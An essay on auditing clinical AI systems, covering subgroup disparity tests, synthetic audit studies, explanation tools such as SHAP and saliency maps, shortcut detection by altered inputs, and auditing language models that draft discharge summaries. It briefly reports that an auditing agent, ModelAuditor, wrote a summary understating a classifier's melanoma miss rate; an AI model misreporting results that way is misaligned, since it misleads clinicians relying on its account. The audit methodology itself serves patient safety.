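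Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix a badly chosen comparison. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* describes software that audited a model for detecting an enlarged heart, using the model's own predictions to sort 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 groups. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded characteristics such as age, race and X-ray view. The group with 98% sensitivity and 2% specificity consisted almost entirely of images the model had classified as positive, and any such group will have high sensitivity and low specificity, whatever the patients are like. Another poorly performing group included many patients with pacemakers, which is a more useful lead because a radiologist can check it.

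### Leads to confirm or formal tests

Liu and colleagues say that auditors should not use subgroup analysis to test hypotheses, because real gaps are easy to miss in small groups and making many comparisons produces false ones. They treat a poor result in a group as a lead to confirm in a large enough sample.

Statisticians have developed formal tests for the same task. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, separate flagging a group that the system serves badly from certifying one that it serves adequately. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they require the limits they calculate for certificates to hold for all groups at once, but for flags they control only the expected share that are false. They tested the method on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records on 6,781 people in 58 groups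 defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false-positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with an expected share of false flags of at most 10%. The case-level results table already contains all the data this method requires.

The 5-point margin matters because a very large audit can detect gaps too small to affect patients. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) likewise tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance rather than zero. For the sepsis alert, the evidence that the true gap exceeds 5 points is weak (one-sided p-value of about 0.07).

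Liu and colleagues are right about most groups in most audits, because few groups are large enough for a negative result to be informative. But if every finding is only a lead, a vendor can dismiss any of them as chance. A protocol can use both approaches. Before seeing the results, the hospital names a few groups, the main measure and a tolerance, and it tests these formally with a correction for multiple comparisons. It reports all other comparisons as leads, with their intervals. If the hospital had named sensitivity by insurance as its only main comparison, the p-value of 0.012 would count as a finding. As one of ten equal comparisons, the gap is a lead, and the hospital should check it on the next year's admissions. A second audit of the same size would miss a true gap of 12.5 points about 30% of the time, so one failure to confirm the gap would not rule it out.

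When a group is small, the verdict can also depend on who bears the burden of proof. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) compares two rules. The "optimist" presumes that a model is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" presumes that it is not good enough until the data show that it is. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 55% in every group. On the 120 cases in group B, the paper's formula gives a range of 42.5% to 57.5%. The optimist passes the alert because the top of the range is above 55%, and the pessimist fails it because the bottom is below 55%.

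Under the optimist's rule, a hospital with few records from a minority group will nearly always pass, so it has little reason to collect more. The pessimist's rule gives hospitals a reason to collect data, but almost every system would fail for some group because there are so many combinations to pass. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 in one European example. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) suggests a more practical option, which is to label a group "unresolved" when it is too small to judge. Auditors can then collect more cases, merge related groups, or look at other evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how they relate to group membership. A hospital could apply the pessimist's rule to the few groups it named in advance and label any others unresolved if they are too small to judge.

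### KAISEN's test of a complete audit

*KAISEN* tested a complete audit procedure on synthetic data with known answers. The study generated three separate cohorts of 12,000 patients for each of 16 disease tasks, including sepsis, and gave the patients 15 attributes such as race, income, insurance and housing. It then built in faults. In one setting, the model relied on misleading inputs for disadvantaged patients, and in another, about 40% of uninsured patients had the wrong outcome label. The results show how the audit behaves under controlled conditions, but they don't measure the size of any gap among real patients.

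The team first found that a gap's size is a poor guide to whether a test will detect it. The equalized odds difference by race averaged 27 points and was significant in 11 of the 16 diseases. The difference by food security was smaller, at 18.5 points, but significant in all 16. The smallest racial group averaged nine patients with the condition, and the smallest food security group averaged 123. Across the 15 attributes, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the number of diseases with a significant result was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when the team divided each gap by its minimum detectable gap.

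The gap between age groups was 11 points and never significant, but the minimum detectable gap was 33 points, so the result is unresolved. The largest gap, 70 points, was between groups defined by both race and insurance. The minimum detectable gap for that comparison was 102 points, which is larger than any possible gap.

These minimums overstate the smallest detectable gap, because the formula treats every group as if it were as small as the smallest one. For the sepsis alert, that would give about 18 points instead of 14. Seven attributes had gaps below their stated minimum that were still significant in all 16 diseases.

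The second finding is that improving one measure does not guarantee improving another. The team tried two corrections in 48 runs, with one run for each disease and cohort. Setting a separate alert threshold for each insurance group reduced the equalized odds difference in all 48, by an average of 28.5 points. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group improved calibration in 33 runs, but it reduced the equalized odds difference in only 19 and increased it in 28. A vendor who reports better calibration has therefore not shown that error rates are more equal.

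The third finding concerns a diagnostic meant to tell whether a gap comes from the model or from faulty labels. It alters inputs that may stand in for group membership and measures how far the predictions move. It also checks whether predictions and labels disagree more in the affected group. When the team gave it the right inputs and built in at most one fault, it was correct in all 144 cases. When they gave it unrelated inputs in 48 cases where the model was at fault, it missed the fault every time. It reported no material disparity in 36 of these cases and attributed the gap to the labels in the other 12, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. It also did badly in the 48 cases with both faults, because it can name only one cause. It named the model in 21 and the labels in 27.

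An auditor who uses such a tool should therefore write down beforehand which inputs to alter and why, and print that list beside the result.

Finally, alarm thresholds did not transfer between cohorts. The team's software tracked the equalized odds difference in successive batches of 1,200 patients, added up the increases above a baseline, and raised an alarm when the total crossed a threshold. At the main setting, it detected 40 of 48 planted deteriorations and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed deteriorations came from another. The software set a higher threshold where the baseline was noisier, so it was least sensitive in the cohort where the change was hardest to see. Although the test covered only three cohorts, the result is a good reason for a hospital to set alarm thresholds on its own data.

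### Groups in which equally good models disagree

An audit of one model also doesn't show whether an equally good model would give the same patients the same results. Two models can have the same overall AUROC and still rank particular patients differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If the vendor replaced the sepsis alert with a version that was just as accurate overall, sensitivity in group B could rise or fall.

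*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) proposes finding the most vulnerable groups by scoring each one on how much two models' AUROCs differ there and on how many of its patients die. Adu Bonsu trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a logistic regression to predict death in hospital among intensive care patients. The test covered 158 groups, chosen in advance, in 50,650 admissions.

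In nine groups, the difference in AUROC was clearly above the threshold of 0.05. Only one of these, the 3,386 patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough to test adequately. Patients aged 80 or over with a cardiac diagnosis had the highest score but numbered only 581. No group met all the criteria for high priority. Overall, 36.5% of the groups were large enough, but no group defined by three characteristics was.

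However, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.802 and the logistic regression 0.753, a difference of 0.049. This exceeds the limit of 0.02 that Adu Bonsu had set for calling models comparable, and he openly reports this without changing the limit. The difference is also almost as large as the 0.05 floor, so some of the disagreement within groups may only reflect that one model is worse. Of the five models in the study, only one based on gradient-boosted trees, with an AUROC of 0.791, came within 0.02 of the random forest. Comparing those two would be a fairer test of the idea.

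The ranking of groups was also unstable. A group's score in the test data had almost no relation to the difference between the models for that group in a separate set of patients (rank correlation 0.03). A hospital could use the method to choose groups for a closer look when a vendor offers a new version, but shouldn't rely on their order.

### Testing the audit itself

A hospital can test its own audit much as *KAISEN* did, starting with the results table it already has.

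An auditor can test the audit by planting a fault and checking whether the audit finds it. For the sepsis alert, the auditor could pick 120 of the 600 sepsis cases at random, call them a group, and change 17 of their correct alerts to missed cases, which creates a gap of about 14 points. If this is repeated 1,000 times, the analysis should flag the group about 80% of the time. A much lower figure would suggest a mistake in the code or the calculation. In a similar simulation, Adu Bonsu planted a failure in one group. The full score ranked that group first in 74.6% of trials, compared with 11.4% for the difference in AUROC alone.

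In a negative control, the auditor plants no fault and compares groups that should not differ. The auditor splits patients into two groups at random and runs the analysis, then repeats both steps many times. About 5% of the repeats should give a p-value below 0.05. If the share is much higher, the auditor may have counted several admissions of one patient as independent cases, though this error shows up only if the random split keeps each patient's admissions together. The random splits also show how much groups differ by chance alone, which for groups the size of A and B would be an average of 4 points in sensitivity.

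Negative controls are particularly important for small groups, where the usual formulas are unreliable. In Adu Bonsu's simulations with 25 patients per group and no true difference, the procedure reported a difference in 60.6% of trials.

Publishing the analysis code lets outsiders repeat these checks, and a hospital can publish its code without releasing patient records. Adu Bonsu and the *KAISEN* team both published theirs, and Cherian and Candès offer their method as a free software package. Published code can still contain mistakes. Scripts generated every figure in the *KAISEN* paper, yet its table of sample sizes is inconsistent. For 1,000 patients per group, the table gives a 15% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, but it also gives a minimum detectable gap of 4.6 points, which would put that chance above 80%. Probably one column counts only patients with the condition and the other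 counts everyone. The paper's main formula counts only patients with the condition and gives about 1,300 per group for a 5-point gap, close to the 1,500 for the sepsis alert.

A second team is more likely to catch such mistakes if it works from the original records and the written protocol, without the first team's code or results table. The two teams can then compare their two-by-two tables for each group before anyone interprets them. If one team counts 120 sepsis cases in group B and the other counts 135, they have probably applied the definition of sepsis differently or combined the alert's records by different rules. Data work took much of the time in the Stanford audit, so a hospital might repeat the full audit only for systems that could seriously harm patients. For other systems, the second team could recalculate a sample of the figures.

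## Using explanation tools and altered inputs to find shortcuts

A system can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and the case-level results table won't show it. The usual cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a neural network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Such a model can score well at the hospital that trained it and fail when that hospital buys new equipment.

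Auditors can look for shortcuts with explanation tools, which estimate how much each part of an input influenced the output, and with altered-input tests, which change one feature and measure how the output changes. They can use an explanation to identify a possible shortcut, then alter that feature to check whether the model relies on it.

### How the main tools work

SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and gives each input a share of the difference between that average and the prediction for one patient. The share of input i is:

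φᵢ = sum, over all sets S that leave out i, of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here M is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and f(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The software reveals the inputs one at a time in every possible order, measures how much the prediction changes when input i is revealed, and averages those changes.

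Suppose the invented sepsis alert used only heart rate and lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe illness. One patient's predicted risk is 45%, compared with 9% for the average patient.

| Known inputs | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Lactate only | 25% |
| Heart rate only | 15% |
| Both | 45% |

With two inputs there are only two orders, so each counts for half:

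Lactate: ½ × (25 − 9) + ½ × (45 − 15) = 23 points

Heart rate: ½ × (15 − 9) + ½ × (45 − 25) = 13 points

The shares add up to the full difference of 36 points. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way to divide a prediction so that the shares always add up, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model is changed to depend on it more.

Despite these mathematical guarantees, the result still depends on the auditor's choices. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients, usually as if the inputs were unrelated. Because lactate and blood pressure are related, the model may receive combinations that hardly any real patient has. The choice of comparison patients matters too. If the auditor compared the same patient with intensive care patients whose average predicted risk was 30%, there would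 be only 15 points to divide among the inputs.

A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible sets of inputs, so Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model, tries a sample of them. Deep SHAP is faster but works only for neural networks.

LIME also works for any model. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. For an X-ray, it divides the image into patches and replaces some of them with their average shade. For text, it removes words. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they estimate how much each patch or word contributed to the output. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME weights the copies by a rule of thumb, so these contributions may not add up to the prediction.

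A gradient saliency map shows how much a neural network's score, S, would change if each pixel, x, changed slightly:

E(x) = ∂S ÷ ∂x

The software produces a heat map by colouring the pixels with the largest values. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, where each unit covers a larger area of the image, so its map is coarser. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. All these methods need access to the network's internal calculations.

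A counterfactual image is a realistic copy of an image, changed just enough to make the classifier give a different answer. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes this approach for retinal scans. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the output, whereas a pair of counterfactuals can show which feature did, such as a darker mole or pinker skin.

| Method | What the auditor gets | Access | Type of model |
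|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, LIME | A weight for each input, image patch or word | Black-box | Any |
| Deep SHAP | A weight for each input | White-box | Neural networks |
| Gradient maps, Grad-CAM | A heat map | White-box | Neural networks; Grad-CAM needs convolutional layers |
| Generated counterfactuals | Pairs of altered images | Usually white-box | Image classifiers |
| Altered-input test | The change in output | Black-box | Any |

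### COVID-19 models that read the labels on X-rays

In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington published an audit of models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Other teams had published instructions for building such models but not the trained models. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how the auditors built a representative model from these instructions, made hundreds of variants, and tested them on thousands of X-rays.

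The auditors suspected that a model could score well by learning to recognise which collection an image came from, because the positive images came from one collection and the negative images from another. The models did well on images held back from the original data, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals, according to the university's Allen School (2021). The auditors also trained models on images from a single region, which they expected to be less prone to the problem, but these models did worse on outside images too.

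The auditors first saw signs of possible shortcuts in saliency maps. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text markers, arrows or the corners of the image. The auditors then swapped the text between positive and negative X-rays and found that the models' performance depended on it. They also used a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, which usually flipped the classifiers' predictions. Janizek warned that a model may appear to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems may become visible only across many.

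Performance changed a lot with the data but little with the architecture. This is encouraging for a common protocol, because a test for shortcuts in the data doesn't need to depend on the model's design.

### Five skin cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

A text marker is easy to see on a saliency map, but the features that matter in dermatology, such as a mole's colour, texture and borders, occupy the same pixels. Lee explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that saliency maps are not suited to such features, so her team used counterfactual images instead.

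DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. Two came from smartphone apps, two from academic research, and one was a smaller imitation of the winning model from the 2020 skin cancer competition. For each classifier, the team trained one image generator on each of two image collections. For every reference image, the generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant.

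Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier or answer each image belonged to, and recorded every difference they noticed. The pairs came from 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin, and 92 ordinary clinical photographs. Both dermatologists had first rejected images with visible defects.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
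|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | Nearly always more malignant; present in most pairs | Yes |
| More colours in the mole | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Pinker surrounding skin | More benign for one classifier, more malignant for another | No established use |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermatoscope images | No established use |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in clinical photographs | No established use |

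The team tested the pinkness finding directly. It digitally shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images, changed nothing else, and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made one classifier, DeepDerm, give more benign predictions and made the app Scanoma give more malignant ones, which matched the dermatologists' notes. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change a patient's result.

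It is less clear why darker surrounding skin shifted predictions toward malignancy. The generators could have been reproducing darker skin or dimmer light, and the images don't show which. The method can also miss a feature that is rare in the chosen images or that a dermatologist wouldn't notice or couldn't name.

An audit like this takes a lot of computing and expert time. Each of the ten generators needed between a week and a month on one graphics processor. Examining twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist would need about 24 hours for 960 pairs. The team also needed the classifiers' parameters, which some other developers refused to share. Generated counterfactuals therefore belong in a module for high-risk image classifiers. The colour test needed only black-box access and could be part of any image audit.

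### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

Much of the evidence against relying on explanation tools dates from 2018 to 2022. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heat maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after replacing its learned parameters with random numbers. It also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on randomly shuffled ones. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

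Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same when the model's parameters were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised, although the positive and negative values had changed. Someone judging that map by eye could have mistaken it for a sound explanation.

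*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the images and the task, and guided backpropagation passed its modified test. Guided backpropagation also passed when Arun, Gaw and colleagues repeated the parameter test on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). Passing on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will pass on another, so developers should run the check on the model under audit.

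Arun and colleagues tested eight methods, and each failed at least one criterion. XRAI was the best at locating collapsed lungs, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.224, but a network trained to outline them scored 0.404. A single map of where collapsed lungs usually appear, used for every patient, scored 0.142, which matched or beat most of the methods. XRAI also failed the random-parameter test, which means it was not sensitive to what the model had learned.

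*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but on average its overlap with the correct area was 26.6% worse than the radiologists', and its hit rate (how often the single most highlighted point falls inside the correct area) was 29.4% worse. The model detected support devices, such as tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hit rate for them was only 36%.

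A heat map can fail these location tests and still correctly show what the model relied on. If the model relied on a text marker, an accurate map will highlight the marker and miss the disease. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the error comes from the model or the map. Either way, the results rule out using a heat map as a substitute for a system trained to locate disease.

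The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues is the most relevant to auditors because it tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. The team added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained models to estimate bone age, so the models learned to rely on the tag. Heat maps could reveal the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. On images without the tag, there was no tag to highlight, and explanations from the faulty models were too similar to those from sound models to show that anything was wrong. The methods also did poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background, and heat maps sometimes pointed to a tag that the model did not use.

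The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier with the help of explanations. None of the explanations were effective unless the participants knew which shortcuts to look for. Even then, the only method that worked was one that measures how strongly a user-defined concept affects the output, and it worked only for visible shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)*, by contrast, argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

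Deliberate deception is another risk. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that developers can build models that mislead both methods. A hospital should therefore not rely on explanations that only the vendor has produced.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accepted that explanations can describe roughly how a system works in general, but argued that they are unreliable for individual patients and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. A doctor looking at a heat map over a lung, for instance, has to guess whether the model responded to an infection or to something else in the same place. This is a strong argument against showing heat maps to reassure doctors, but auditors could still use them as leads.

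Explanations can still improve decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Adding explanations improved accuracy for 34 of them, reduced it for 20 and left it unchanged for 22. These results show how useful the explanations were, not whether they correctly described the model.

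### Altering the input

An altered-input test follows the same steps for any model:

1. The auditor writes down the suspected feature, the reason for suspecting it, and the largest acceptable effect.
2. The auditor takes cases that the developer did not use for training, adds the feature where it is absent, and removes it where it is present.
3. The auditor makes a control alteration of similar size that should not matter.
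4. The model runs on every version, and the auditor records the outputs in extra columns of the results table.
5. The report gives the average change in score, the number of cases that crossed the threshold in each direction, and the effect on sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

Suppose a heat map for a skin cancer classifier highlights purple ink. Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole before photographing it, so ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training data. The auditor takes 400 images of harmless moles without ink and makes two altered versions of each, one with ink dots beside the mole and one with skin-coloured dots of the same size.

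| Version | Benign result became malignant | Malignant result became benign | Total called malignant | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 40 | 10% |
| Skin-coloured dots | 11 | 3 | 48 | 12% |
| Purple ink | 90 | 2 | 128 | 32% |

The skin-coloured dots show that editing alone has a small effect. Most of the rise with purple ink must come from the ink's colour. Each image is compared with edited versions of itself, so differences between patients can't explain the result.

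One measure of this is the spurious score, from a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. It is the share of cases that switch to the suspect answer when the feature appears, counting only cases that had a different answer without it. Here the score is 90 of 360, or 25%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 30%. The study described models with a score above 85% as relying on the shortcut and models below 10% as normal. Those limits suited an experiment with planted shortcuts, but a hospital would probably want a stricter limit.

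The auditor also removes the ink from 100 melanoma images. If the classifier found 90 of these melanomas with ink and finds 75 without it, the 90% sensitivity is too high an estimate for patients with unmarked moles. Retouching might also damage the image, so as a control the auditor retouches an equal area of bare skin. Photographs of the same moles before and after marking would be better evidence.

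A large change in output doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. Removing lactate from the sepsis alert, for example, would rightly change its predictions too. A clinician has to judge whether the model should use the feature, which can be difficult. DeGrave and colleagues note that brown spots on the surrounding skin may reflect sun exposure, a real risk factor, although no established melanoma guideline includes them.

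A model may still use a feature as a shortcut even if removing that feature barely changes its output. For example, if rulers and ink usually appeared together in the training images, the model might give the same answer as long as one of them remains. The auditor should remove such features together as well as separately.

### Noise, missing values, new scanners and new hospitals

The same method can test how much ordinary variation affects a system's output. For the sepsis alert, the auditor can add random errors to the blood results, no larger than the laboratory's normal measurement error, and count how many of the 10,000 admissions cross the 10% threshold. If many do, whether a patient triggers an alert depends partly on chance.

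To test how the alert handles missing values, the auditor deletes results and runs it again. If it then finds 300 of the 600 sepsis cases instead of 360, sensitivity has dropped from 60% to 50%. Deleting results at random is not very realistic, since a hospital result is usually missing because no doctor ordered the test or the laboratory hasn't finished. The auditor should therefore also delete whole panels and delay recent results. In the Bern intensive care model, predicted risks fell as laboratory results aged, and a delay test might have revealed this fault before staff began using the model.

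Software can change an image's brightness, blur and compression, but this only approximates another scanner. The best test would be to scan the same patients on both machines, which is rarely practical. A hospital can instead compare existing results, as long as it separates the effect of the scanner from differences between the patients, because portable scanners are often used for sicker patients who can't leave their beds. If the AUROC is high overall but close to 0.5 among images from each scanner, the model has probably learned to recognise the scanner.

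Testing at another hospital covers many differences at once, including ones nobody thought to simulate, but the auditor then has to find out which of them caused any drop in performance. The hip fracture detector still ranked images well at Stanford, but its threshold no longer worked, so lower sensitivity there was not evidence of a shortcut on its own. A good result does not always rule out a shortcut either. If both hospitals mark suspicious moles with ink, the classifier can rely on the ink and still do well at both. The second hospital should therefore have different equipment and practices from the first.

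### ModelAuditor

Choosing disturbances takes expertise. ModelAuditor, the language-model agent from *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, automates the choice. It also recommends changes to the training images, such as varied brightness, so that the developer can retrain the model to handle such variation. The researchers tested this advice in three clinical scenarios, with four network designs in each.

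| Scenario | Training data | New test data | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph node slides | Several hospitals | A hospital left out of training | Up to 15% of lost accuracy recovered |
| Disease on chest X-rays | One large collection | A collection from other hospitals | Higher AUROC |
| Skin lesions | A clinic in Vienna | A practice in Australia | Brier score up to 25% better |

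The paper's main claim is that the recommendations recover 15 to 25% of the performance lost under such shifts. The upper figure seems to come from the skin lesions. But the team used all the Vienna images for training and reported results only for Australia, so it can't tell how much performance dropped between the two sites. A 25% better Brier score is a real improvement, but it doesn't mean that 25% of the loss was recovered. For the lymph node slides, the AUROC fell by an average of 7% at the new hospital, and recovering 15% of that would add only about one percentage point.

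Following ModelAuditor's advice on image alterations gave better results than using no alterations or using a general-purpose set designed for everyday photographs. The general-purpose set made the skin lesion results worse. The study did not compare this advice with alterations chosen by a specialist, which would be a harder test.

The team also audited the winning classifier from the 2020 skin cancer competition for use with smartphones in rural clinics. Modest changes in brightness reduced its sensitivity from 59% to 47%. ModelAuditor's written summary included the warning that "this model would miss every third melanoma". The measurement was useful, but the summary a busy clinician would read understated the miss rate. A sensitivity of 47% means missing more than half of melanomas, and the model missed 41% even before the change.

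ModelAuditor costs less than 50 US cents per audit, which makes it a cheap way to draw up a first list of disturbances. A person should check its summary against the results table, and the hospital still needs tests on real images. The tool works only for images, and its developers say that simulated disturbances can never cover everything.

### Explanation checkpoints in NHS safety files

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how staff control it, and a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither specifies what evidence to provide about how an AI model reaches its outputs.

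Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanations to these files at five checkpoints: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after release. This is practical because hospitals already keep these files. Gigiu also recommends recording how stable the explanations are and which model version produced them.

The worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system. SHAP values show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records a risk that it will miss unusual presentations and retrains it. Afterward, new SHAP values look more balanced and LIME explanations match what clinicians expect. The safety case includes both as validation evidence.

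The first half of this example uses SHAP well, because the team treats an odd pattern as a hazard that someone must investigate. The second half is less convincing, because balanced SHAP values don't show that the new model finds more sepsis in patients with unusual symptoms. The team would need to compare sensitivity in those patients before and after retraining, and the example gives no such figures. Lactate's share may also have been low simply because few patients had the test, or because SHAP attributed its effect to a related input.

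Gigiu acknowledges that explanations can be unstable, that they should support other safety tests rather than replace them, and that nobody has tried the framework in a live NHS setting. The framework is a reasonable plan for where to file explanations, but there is no evidence yet that filing them makes patients safer.

### What to require, and what not to accept as proof

A protocol can't require the same form of explanation from every system, but it can require every record to name the tool, its version and settings, the comparison patients, and the rule for choosing cases. The rule is needed so that nobody can select only the most favorable heat maps. The auditor should repeat the analysis with a different random seed and report whether the explanation changes. For gradient-based maps, the developer should also provide the result of a random-parameter test on the model under audit.

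Altered-input tests can go in the core of the protocol, because they need only black-box access and produce numbers that fit the results table. Someone still has to choose the features to alter for each use. The report should include every suspected shortcut, with its altered-input result and control, even if the test did not confirm it. SHAP, heat maps and generated counterfactuals belong in modules.

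| What a vendor may offer | Why it isn't proof | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A heat map centred on the disease | It shows where, not what, and some methods give similar maps for a random network | Outputs with the diseased area hidden and with the background hidden |
| SHAP values that favour sensible inputs | Related inputs share credit, and a developer can build a model that misleads SHAP | Altered-input tests run by the hospital or an outside auditor |
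| No suspicious features in the explanations | The shortcut may be invisible or absent from the chosen images | Results from a hospital with different equipment and habits |
| Clinicians who find the explanations convincing | This measures trust | Clinicians' accuracy with and without the explanations |

A language model's written reasons need the same caution. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how a fluent explanation can persuade people of a wrong diagnosis. An auditor who reports "no shortcut" should always list the features they altered. In *KAISEN*, a diagnostic given the wrong inputs missed the model's fault in all 48 cases without any warning.

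## Auditing language models with the same protocol

Suppose the invented hospital also uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, which a doctor checks and signs. The auditors can follow the same steps as for the sepsis alert, but a page of text doesn't fit into a two-by-two table, so they need substitutes for several measures. They face the same problem with clinical agents, which are language models that take a series of actions, such as deciding how urgently a patient needs care, ordering tests and choosing a painkiller.

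| Core step | Sepsis alert | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Patients, ward, response to an alert | The same, plus forbidden outputs and actions |
| Version record | Version number, threshold | Version number, full prompt, settings, retrieved documents |
| True outcome | Sepsis or no sepsis | Facts the text must contain, or acceptable actions |
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of required facts included |
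| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that are correct | Share of statements that the patient's record supports |
| Calibration | Predicted risk against observed rate | Confidence against the share of correct answers |
| Patient groups | Comparison of groups | The same, plus tests that change only the patient's described identity |
| Repeated runs | Normally identical | Often different, so the audit has to measure how often |

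### Limits on the task and a record of each run

A language model will respond to almost any request, so a description of its intended use has to include what it must not do. *From principles to practice* (Liu, Chen and Ko, 2026) asks hospitals to specify forbidden outputs and actions, and when the system should refuse or hand the case to a person. It also says that a draft note is fundamentally different from a signed entry in the medical record. The invented hospital might let its model summarise a stay but not change a dose or file a summary that no doctor has approved. Auditors can test these limits by trying to cross them. For example, they could submit a record with no medication list and check whether the draft mentions the gap or fills it with plausible drugs.

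The version number alone doesn't identify the system, because the hospital can change the output by rewording the prompt or adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on the same pain cases. Depending on the configuration, the models gave the reference patient, a White man, the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Much of that range reflects differences between models, but results also varied between settings of a single model.

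Some systems search a library of guidelines or patient notes before they write. The log should keep a copy of whatever the search returned. If a summary recommends an outdated dose, the auditor can then tell whether the model invented the dose or repeated it from an old guideline, since the two faults need different fixes.

### Omissions and invented facts

In a hypothetical audit, clinicians read the records of 400 hospital stays and list ten facts that the summary of each stay must contain, such as the diagnosis, new drugs and test results still pending. The model's draft summaries include 3,600 of these 4,000 facts, or 90%. The drafts contain 10,000 separate statements, of which the records support 9,800, or 98%. The other 200 are wrong or invented. Specificity has no counterpart here, because nobody can count all the facts that a summary correctly left out.

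These percentages don't show how many patients are affected. The 200 unsupported statements could be spread over 200 of the 400 summaries or concentrated in ten. The percentages also give a missing drug allergy the same weight as a missing normal blood result. The auditors should grade each error by the harm it could do and report the share of summaries with at least one serious error.

A single score can hide such errors. *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the care of nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. One part of the test had 103 open questions, with a total of 1,069 requirements that good answers should meet and 657 errors that they should avoid. Answers earned points for meeting requirements, and lost two points for each major error and one for each minor error. GPT-5.1 had the highest score, 58.4 out of 100, but the automated grader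 found a major error in 14.6% of its answers. Under this scoring system, enough correct recommendations can offset a dangerous one. The worst-part rule in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* prevents this.

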